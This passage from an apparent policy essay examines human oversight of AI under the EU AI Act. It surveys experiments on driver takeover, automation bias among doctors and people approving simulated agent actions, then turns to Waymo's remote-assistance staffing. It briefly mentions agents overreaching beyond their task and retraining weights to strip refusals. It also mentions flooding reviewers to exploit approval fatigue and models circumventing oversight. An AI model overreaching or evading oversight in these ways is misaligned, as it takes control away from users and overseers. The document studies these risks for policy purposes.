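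It is also unclear how much it takes to change a system's purpose. Writing permanent instructions for ranking applicants probably changes it. A recruiter pasting ten CVs into the assistant one afternoon, perhaps without her employer's knowledge, is a harder case. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which applies from the same dates as the other high-risk rules.

### Broad claims and paragraph 12

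An assistant advertised for "any task" raises a different question, because nobody has changed its purpose. The provider neither mentioned recruitment nor ruled it out. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, addresses this situation.

The paragraph covers everything the provider publishes or agrees: instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documents. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, which would make the system high-risk. This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough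 if the provider's examples or general presentation promote them. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

The assistant is high-risk if its terms of service forbid employment decisions but its website shows a recruiter with a shortlist. If the company removes that image and repeats the ban in its advertising and manuals, the assistant probably isn't high-risk. Paragraph 12 covers how a provider describes its product and doesn't require the software to refuse the forbidden task. The assistant could still be able to rank applicants, and an employer who used it to do so would become the provider under Article 25.

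The legal basis for this reading is open to challenge. Intended purpose depends on what the provider specifies in its materials, so a company could argue that a use it never mentioned is not an intended purpose. The draft also distinguishes intended use from reasonably foreseeable misuse in paragraph 10, yet treats foreseeability as a sign of the provider's intention in paragraph 12. The best reply is that a company that sells a product for every purpose can hardly call recruitment a misuse. I find this convincing for an assistant advertised as suitable for any business task, but less so for one whose maker says little about its uses.

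If the classification stood, the provider would need to meet Article 14 for every high-risk use it had not excluded, from marking exams to assessing asylum claims. These uses have different overseers and different consequences when the system stops, so a single product could hardly satisfy the article for all of them. Paragraph 12 will therefore probably lead providers to write better exclusions. Anyone who ignores an exclusion must then provide the oversight without the original provider's help.

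According to *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, a system can fall outside the draft's high-risk category if it does only preparatory or organisational work, such as classifying documents. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, so an agent might qualify if it files job applications by date but not if it scores the applicants. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the draft also covers agents that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. A company could not easily avoid the rules by dividing recruitment into harmless tasks for five agents.

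Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The text was still a draft in early December.

### One model in three jobs

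Suppose one company's model is used in three products. A hospital's IT department uses it to sort emergency patients by urgency. The company itself sells a general office agent built on it. A robot maker uses the model to decide which part a factory robot picks up next and what path its arm takes.

Annex III of the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the hospital's tool is high-risk whether or not it also counts as a medical device. Because the hospital developed the tool for its own use, it is both provider and deployer. It has to design the tool so that nurses can override it, and give them the training and authority to do so. A public hospital must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

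When a hospital uses a general-purpose model to rank patients for triage, the nurse can ignore a ranking, and the IT department can switch off the tool. The model company can cut off the hospital's access, but it doesn't know which patients are waiting. The safe state is ordinary triage by nurses, which works only if enough of them are on duty and have kept up their triage skills. If the hospital has cut its triage staff because the tool works well, switching it off could be dangerous.

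Whether the office agent is high-risk depends on the company's materials. If they meet the test in paragraph 12, the agent is not high-risk and nobody owes Article 14 oversight for booking rooms and sending invitations. Otherwise, the company owes that oversight for the agent as a whole. The user can press stop, an administrator can revoke the agent's access to email and files, and the company can suspend the account, but none of them has an obvious safe state to aim for. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave two incomplete copies, so finishing the job could be safer.

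If a fault in the robot maker's planner could injure someone, the planner is a safety component and therefore high-risk. But machinery is now in Section B of Annex I to the AI Act, so the human oversight duty will apply to the robot maker only through machinery law. The requirements that the Commission must add to that law have to reflect Article 14, on human oversight. They need not reflect Article 26, on deployers, or Article 25, which requires written agreements between providers and suppliers. The robot maker would still get the documentation that Article 53 guarantees to anyone building on the model.

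Anyone near the robot can press its emergency stop, which should work without input from the planner. The arm halts and its brakes hold the load. This is a good safe state, and because the machine around the model provides it, it would work equally well with a different or much worse model.

| Use of the model | Who owes oversight | Who could stop it | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage aid | The hospital, as provider and deployer | Nurse, for one patient; IT department, for the whole tool | Triage by nurses, if enough are available |
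| General office agent | The model company, unless it consistently excludes high-risk uses; an employer that gives it such a use | User, administrator or model company | None that fits every task |
| Factory robot's planner | The robot maker, through machinery law | Anyone at the emergency stop | Arm halted with its load held |

### What makes the duty hard to apply

The model company supplies the same model each time without knowing the setting in which it is used. It may learn something from user feedback, incident reports and public forums, which the Code gives as examples of monitoring. The Code requires monitoring inside AI systems only where the signatory itself provides or deploys them. The company also has good reasons not to look further. For example, a hospital should not let its supplier read patients' records merely so that the supplier can see how the hospital uses the model.

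The company also doesn't know who the overseer will be. Car makers can check that the fallback user is in the seat and awake. An office agent may have an attentive user, a user running several other agents, or nobody if it works overnight. A designer who doesn't know whether anyone is watching can't sensibly decide how loud a warning should be or how long the agent should wait for an answer.

Information also goes out of date as it moves down the supply chain. Suppose the hospital tests its triage aid for three months, learns that it underrates chest pain in younger women, and trains its nurses to look out for this. If the model company then replaces the model with a newer version, that weakness may disappear and another may take its place, leaving the nurses watching for the wrong mistake. A written agreement could require notice of updates, and the hospital could insist on keeping a fixed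 version, but a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get these terms.

Whether an AI agent's action can be undone often depends on the customer's systems. A deleted file can be restored if the customer keeps backups, but otherwise the loss may be permanent. A developer who doesn't know whether the customer keeps backups can't mark the dangerous actions in advance. The developer could make the agent ask for approval before every deletion, payment and email, but a user who has to approve fifty harmless steps may stop reading the requests.

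Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone may have a copy, and the company can only ask people to stop using it. If customers use the model only through the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it for everyone within minutes. People can also retrain a copy to remove its refusals, which is why the Code lists the vulnerability of a model's guardrails as a source of risk. The Code requires signatories to consider their release strategy when they choose safety measures, and suggests not publishing the weights at first. Its security duties for a model end once the weights are public.

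Running a published copy of a model doesn't always make local oversight worse. The robot's emergency stop works whether the planner runs in the factory or on a distant server, and a hospital with its own copy doesn't have to worry about unannounced updates. But only the hospital can switch that copy off, and if someone discovers a serious fault, the developer may have no way to find out which hospitals are affected.

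### The AI Office and systems built by the model's developer

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office exclusive power to supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group. The Office also supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026) dates these powers from 2 August 2026, well before the high-risk rules that the Office will enforce take effect.

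However, national authorities remain responsible for AI related to the products in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery, for AI in critical infrastructure and the courts, and for certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Of the three products in the example, only the office agent comes under the AI Office, because the hospital and the robot maker are separate companies from the model's developer. The robot would be excluded even if its maker had developed the model.

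Under this arrangement, one regulator sees the evidence about both the office agent and the model behind it. The AI Office can order the company to explain the system and give access to it. It can also inspect the company's premises, impose fines and, after notifying the national authorities concerned, have a system withdrawn from the market. If a company under investigation offers commitments, the Office can make them binding. It could therefore hold the maker of a high-risk agent to a promise that the agent will ask before taking irreversible steps, without waiting for a technical standard.

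The AI Office's power covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group. Other deployers remain under national supervision, according to the preamble of the European Union's amending regulation. If an employer misuses the agent to rank applicants, one authority may have to examine the agent's design while another examines how the employer staffed its oversight. A national authority that suspects the provider can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

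### Frontier-AI laws in the United States

American laws on the most advanced models impose duties on developers similar to those in the EU's chapter on models, but have no equivalent of Article 14. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before release and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. This requirement is close to the Code's concern with loss of control and, like the Code, gives users no right to stop anything. New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

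Apollo Research notes that the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also covers loss of control. The bill would require developers to submit advanced models to a government testing programme before release. The main frontier-AI bills proposed in Congress in 2026 would likewise set up federal evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December.

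Blocking a release is a strong intervention, which a federal agency would make before most people had used the model. It would do little for an office worker whose agent is halfway through sending the wrong invitations. She would still depend on the controls that the agent's maker and her employer chose to give her.

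## Experiments on people supervising automated systems

Vehicle law gives a driver at least ten seconds to take the wheel. Article 14 will require that a radiologist be able to reject a system's rating, while an office worker using an AI agent depends on whatever approval prompts its maker has built in. Researchers have put people in similar positions and measured what they do. Drivers usually take over within a few seconds, though some take far longer. Radiologists and other doctors often accept wrong advice, even after training. People asked to approve an agent's actions one at a time let through about 40% of those that went beyond the task.

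### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Takeover time was measured from the request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of 520 average times for different conditions was 2.72 seconds.

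The ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157 is almost four times the overall average takeover time. But the averages in individual experiments run from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and much of that range reflects how much time the drivers had. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average in urgent conditions, such as a collision at most eight seconds away, and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one, since some studies found that drivers with little time braked hard or steered sharply.

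The meta-analysis also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

| Change in the experiment | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Warning by light alone, instead of sound or vibration | 1.41 s slower |
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Phone or other device in the hand | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with nothing else to do | 1.19 s slower |
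| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |

The results for warnings and closed eyes rest on five or fewer studies each. Regulation 157 already deals with the warning and the car's own screen, but the car can't make the driver put down a phone. The practice effect suggests that the overall average is too low for real drivers. In 92 of the 129 experiments the same people went through several conditions, so many had already practised, unlike a commuter who gets one takeover demand a month.

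Safety depends more on the slowest drivers than on the average. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time in a condition and its standard deviation, so takeover times tend to vary more in conditions that slow drivers down. For example, if takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times with a long tail of slow responses, a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second imply that about one driver in 15,000 needs more than ten seconds. With a mean of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, it is about one in 70. The mean is less than 50% higher in the second case, but the share of drivers who need more than ten seconds is over 200 times as large. The standard deviations are only illustrative.

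Zhang and colleagues warn against using their analysis to decide how much time drivers need to take over safely. Crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and the published averages left out drivers who never responded. They describe two earlier reviews that did suggest figures. One, covering 11 studies, concluded that anything under seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other, covering 17, concluded that ten seconds was adequate. Ten seconds is therefore a defensible minimum for a driver who is awake, but it would be a poor safeguard by itself, which is why Regulation 157 also requires the car to stop if nobody reacts.

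Later work has looked more closely at the takeover itself. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that drivers who understood the situation better looked up and operated the mode switch sooner, but that this understanding added little to explaining how long the takeover took. For *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), researchers at Delft varied the traffic and gave drivers memory tasks in a simulated car at 100 km/h. The request to take over came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started driving, so no driver had been out of the driving task for more than a minute, compared with half an hour for the driver in the motorway example.

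*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) covers ordinary driving, largely with systems that require the driver to keep watching. Because many of the drivers took over on their own initiative, without a request from the system, the researchers timed the first action relative to the moment the automation switched off. Takeover time in a simulator is measured from the request, so the two are not directly comparable.

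### Radiologists given wrong advice

A radiologist has plenty of time and does the task throughout, so slowness is a smaller concern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images, which guides the next step in a patient's care. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

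| Readers' experience | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference. When they were wrong, the most experienced group, which had only five members, did more than twice as well as the least experienced but still got more than half of the cases wrong. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the readers would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the system was a simulation. The readers believed it was a new AI product, and the figures do not carry over directly to a tool in daily use.

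In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a real software product that marks suspicious areas, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The median share of these cancers that readers caught fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. The readers also fixed their eyes on these images slightly less often when using the software.

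Readers did better with AI when the software marked a healthy breast, correctly clearing 39% of those cases compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false alarm when working alone and two did so with the software. A mark may prompt a second look, after which the reader can dismiss it, while a missing mark gives the reader nothing to check. The study was a small pilot, and because every reader saw the cases without AI first, the change could partly reflect the order. Still, experienced readers lost almost half their sensitivity, which is a serious result for software whose maker relies on a human reader to catch what it misses.

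Experience seems to protect people better against false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked alone and 23% when they saw the mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

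How often software misleads people in practice depends on how often it is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 observations with a model's assistance. The model's prediction was incorrect in 120 of them, and in 12 of those, under the trial's strict definition, the pathologist adopted the error and made the diagnosis worse. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the model's errors. The first figure can reassure a hospital concerned with total errors, but the second is more relevant to a regulator assessing whether the human check works.

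### Doctors with language models

Unlike the mammogram software, which gives a category or a mark, a language model gives a fluent argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how errors in that argument affect doctors' diagnoses. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half had access to ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half had access to recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

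The doctors offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment the gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop was about 28 points per case. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors did so.

The trial had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the damage without removing it. But many of these doctors followed the model even though they knew it could be wrong, and they had far more preparation than Article 14 seems to demand when it requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias.

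Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each citation supported the answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with CORA. Thirty-seven doctors improved and one got worse.

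When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched in 77% of cases with a citation that seemed supportive and 34% of cases without one. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases with such a citation, compared with 23 of 25 without one. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged which citations were supportive, so the experiment shows only an association. Still, it makes sense that a reader who has checked the source and found it convincing is hard to make skeptical again.

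### Approving an agent's actions

Unlike the doctor, the office worker often has to judge whether an action belongs to the task she set, rather than whether something is true. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who don't work in software supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The analysis covers 113 of them. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for the stated goals and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

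One group approved or denied every action. A second saw only the ten actions that a reviewing model passed on, which included all seven that overreached. The third wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| How people supervised the agent | Average prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
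| Approve every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Approve what a model passes on | 10 | 53.9% |
| Write standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The group asked to approve each action did best but still let through four in ten of the actions it should have stopped. Its members spent a little under eight seconds per action. The group using standing rules did worst, mainly because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so users' sense of control is weak evidence that they have it.

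Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. The study counted calling the airport to confirm a flight as overreach because nobody had asked for it, and about nine in ten participants who approved actions one by one allowed the call. Participants had no real money or messages at stake, and Yan recruited part of the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. The gap between standing rules and the reviewing model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

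Many people who work on agents expect human checking to get worse as approval requests increase. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both name approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing without looking, as a central weakness of confirmation prompts. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. Sending more actions for review improved oversight up to a point and then made it worse, and an attacker could exploit the fatigue by flooding the reviewer with requests. Turan notes that these model results need to be tested in a study with real people.

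Yan's experiment offers only partial support. People who saw ten prompts blocked no more than people who saw 18, so fewer prompts alone did not make people more careful. But the groups differed in other ways, and 18 prompts in one sitting is very few. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some users of coding agents turn the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session.

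### When the pair does worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments. On average, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

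The comparison is strict, because a person working with a machine can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the machine alone. The systems in those experiments are also old. Later trials with doctors have mostly followed the same pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials. In the first, from 2025, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In the second, from 2026, doctors diagnosed better with AI, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but the pairs again showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

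Chanda and colleagues published counts that can be used to find where such losses arise. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), the doctors alone in 521, and the doctors with CORA in 608.

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644) | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong (92) | 31 | 61 |

When overseeing CORA, the doctors caught 31 of its 92 errors. They also ended up with a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA's was correct, usually because they kept their own first answer. The 61 errors they missed included all 44 that CORA made on questions the doctors had also got wrong when working alone.

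The experiments used exam-style questions, which count every error the same. In practice, some errors do patients more harm than others, so a doctor who stops a few dangerous ones might make patients safer even if the average score is slightly lower. Still, the results undermine the assumption that having a competent person review the output is enough to make a system safer, and improving on that output gets harder as the system gets better.

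### Remedies

Drivers, doctors and people supervising agents all have limited attention for checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on aviation, medicine and military studies. They attributed both complacency about automation and bias towards its advice to how people allocate attention, and found that people are most likely to skip independent checks when their mental load is heavy.

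Drivers, radiologists and people who approve an AI agent's actions fail in different ways. The driver has to bring his attention back to the road quickly, and a loud warning, a free hand and a few practice runs help him do that. The radiologist is already looking at the image, so a louder alarm would not help her. She needs a way to tell when to distrust the software. The person approving an agent's actions needs that too, and also has to remember what she authorised.

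Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). Later trials have tested measures similar to the first two.

#### Explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked alone. Another saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, the third saw its ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, and the fourth saw its step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The other two versions made no statistically reliable difference.

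When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its ranked list of diagnoses adopted its first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. The rate was 25% to 31% with a single diagnosis and 30% with step-by-step reasoning. This result conflicts with the FDA's 2022 view that a single recommendation is riskier than a list. One experiment can't establish which is riskier, but it does show that a list of alternatives is not a reliable safeguard.

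The step-by-step format also made GPT-4 itself more accurate, at 80% compared with 65% for the first item on the list. When the researchers considered only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, so part of the gain came from better answers. A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, found that visual explanations did not undo the harm from systematically biased advice.

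#### Confidence displays and a second reviewer

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had AI training. They evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmarks, plus a score and a traffic light for each case. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

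The traffic light was based on the average of ratings from three other language models, not on ChatGPT's rating of its own confidence, so it worked as an inexpensive second reviewer. It can help only when the other models don't make the same mistake. Planted errors are a favourable test because the researchers wrote them, and the other models had no particular reason to make them too. Errors that several models have learned from similar data could get a green light.

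When an automated reviewer detects a problem, a person may still have to act on it. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model referred all seven overreaching actions to people, who approved 46% of them. The prompts deliberately described each action without advising for or against it, so participants could not tell that the model had flagged the action as suspicious. People might reject more of these actions if the prompts included a warning.

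#### Answering first and training

Sterz and colleagues mention withholding the machine's answer until the person has reached their own, and Chanda and colleagues built their experiment this way. The method makes doctors pause and records what they thought before seeing the advice. Doctors still gave up their right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong. The method may have prevented some mistakes, but the experiment had no group that saw CORA's answer first for comparison.

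Drivers who have taken over from the automation once before do so about a second faster on average, and Zhang and colleagues recommend putting effort into preparing drivers rather than designing new kinds of warning. Practice works for drivers because they are learning a movement and a routine. The trial in Pakistan suggests that general training on AI gives doctors much less to practise. It can teach them that language models make mistakes, but not which recommendations are wrong. Training on a particular product's known weaknesses might be more useful, as long as an update doesn't change them.

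### What a test session leaves out

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most real work. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in the main batch wrong, Yan's agent overreached in 39% of its actions, and both trials with planted diagnostic errors put them in half the cases. Researchers do this to keep the number of cases manageable. At the lung pathology model's error rate of about 2.3%, a reader would have to review more than 500 cases to see 12 wrong predictions.

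Nobody can tell from a laboratory session which way this distorts the results. People who meet many errors may grow suspicious and start checking, in which case the experiments understate the danger. The experiments may also overstate it, because participants who have used a system for an hour can't have learned where it tends to fail. In ordinary use, a radiologist can learn this over time if her hospital tells her which cancers the software missed.

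Participants also know they are in a study, and they have no patients waiting and no manager counting finished reports. In an editorial on the screening study, AuntMinnie reports, Abbasi and Giess call for research in varied clinical settings as radiologists gain experience with these tools. A radiologist in her fifth year with the same software may know its weaknesses well, or may have stopped looking at the images it leaves unmarked. Researchers can't tell which is true from a session of 50 mammograms.

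## Operating records of supervised systems

Records from systems in service cover years of work with real passengers and patients, whereas a test session might cover only 50 mammograms. Most of these records are private. Companies that run driverless cars disclose some information about the people who stand by to help, but not how often the cars request help. Hospital software logs the alerts that doctors dismiss, and researchers can sometimes compare those logs with patients' charts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures on how often people approve or interrupt its coding agent.

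### One assistant for 43 cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in six American cities. In February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for roughly every 43 vehicles. Each week, the fleet drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides.

The assistants wait in a pool until a car sends a question, give it information or advice, and return to the pool, so no assistant watches 43 cars. The car keeps driving while it waits and can reject the advice. The 70 assistants include an emergency team that talks to police and firefighters and deals with the aftermath of collisions, so fewer than 70 are free for ordinary questions.

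Under this arrangement, a person looks only when the car requests help. If the software misreads a scene without detecting the error, it sends no request. Even a complete count of requests would therefore measure how often the software registered uncertainty, not how often it was wrong.

### The Markey inquiry

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions to seven companies that operate automated vehicles. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Markey's office published its findings at the end of March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

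| Company | What remote staff can do | Staffing disclosed | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise; in rare cases prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder | About 70 on duty, about half of them abroad | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Advise; as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Two US centres, no number | Not given |
| Aurora (lorries) | Advise | Two US centres, no number | Not given |
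| May Mobility | Advise and approve | "Relatively small number" at one US centre | 100–140 ms |
| Motional | Advise and approve | One US centre, no number | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Advise | US only, no number | 200 ms |
| Zoox | Advise | US only, no number | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla is the exception on remote driving. According to its letter, remote staff may take direct control only if every other option has failed, the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car's software grants access. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a narrower tool that gets a stopped car out of a fast lane by making it creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo told the senator that nobody had used the tool outside training.

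Working conditions vary more between companies than job descriptions do. Aurora (2026) assigns its specialists to 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's assistants work shifts of under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and Tesla's typically spend seven and a half hours in the seat. These differences are relevant to what Sterz and colleagues call self-control, but no company published evidence on whether its staff respond less well at the end of a shift.

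Markey's office emphasized signal delay, noting that Waymo's connection to its overseas staff is two-thirds slower than its domestic one, a difference of a tenth of a second. The research the office cites, which found that a 300-millisecond delay can be dangerous, was about remote driving, where a person steers by a delayed picture. Another tenth of a second matters little to an assistant who needs several seconds to understand a question. Bad advice is a more serious worry. All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

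All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help. May Mobility argued that the figures could mislead because companies don't measure this in a standard way, and also called them confidential. Nuro cited security and privacy. Tesla did not address the question in its published answers. Waymo called the raw number immaterial, saying that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant replies.

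Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting round unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by 2026. This is evidence that the software improved at one task, but the percentages don't show whether the number of these interactions fell. If the total number of interactions had grown fifteenfold, the number about obstacles would be roughly unchanged.

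Waymo's argument is partly right, since a car that makes frequent requests may still be very safe. But Waymo also told the senator that it tracks requests by city and time of day to have enough staff. The number of requests is therefore relevant to staffing, which a regulator would want to judge. Markey (2026) complained about the refusals in a letter to NHTSA.

### Why the missing number matters

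The number of assistants a fleet keeps busy depends on three quantities:

assistants busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

The table applies this to 3,000 vehicles on the road at once. The request rates and durations are invented because the real ones are secret.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Minutes per request | Assistants busy on average |
|---|---|---|
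| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 125 |

With 70 people on duty, the service would be lightly loaded in the first row and tightly staffed in the second. In the other two rows, it would fall further behind every minute. The ratio is 43 to 1 in every row, so it cannot show on its own whether staffing is adequate.

Waymo's mileage gives a rough limit on how often its cars can request help, regardless of how many cars are out. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour, or 340 miles an hour for each of the 70 assistants. If each request took a minute of an assistant's time, all 70 would be fully occupied once the cars asked about every six miles. If each took ten seconds, the limit would be about one request per mile. These are averages over the whole week, and a Friday evening would be busier.

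A large pool can absorb ordinary changes in demand well. Suppose requests arrive independently, last a minute on average and keep 63 of the 70 assistants busy. By the standard queueing formula for call centres, a little over a quarter of the requests would have to wait, for about nine seconds on average. An operator with good records could reasonably run a pool that busy on a normal day.

The formula fails when the requests have a common cause, such as the power cut that put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one extra request within a few minutes, each request takes a minute to answer, and 50 of the 70 assistants are busy with normal work. The other 20 would need 50 minutes to clear the queue. If each car sent another request every five minutes because the next junction was dark too, the extra requests alone would occupy 200 people. The queue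 would keep growing until the power returned or the company took cars off the road.

A car's behaviour while it waits then matters more than the staffing. Under Aurora's safety requirements, a truck must remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars stay stopped until someone resolves the problem, in person if necessary. That works for one car, but several hundred taxis stopped at junctions during a blackout could block the streets that fire engines need. A regulator judging a fleet would need to know the peak request rate in the busiest area, how long each request takes, how many staff can be called in, and what a car does if nobody answers. The seven companies published only an outline of the last of these.

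### What doctors do with alerts

Medicine has much longer records of people overruling software, because prescribing systems have for decades warned doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses. Most of these alerts come from simple rules rather than machine learning. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, and the software logs the choice.

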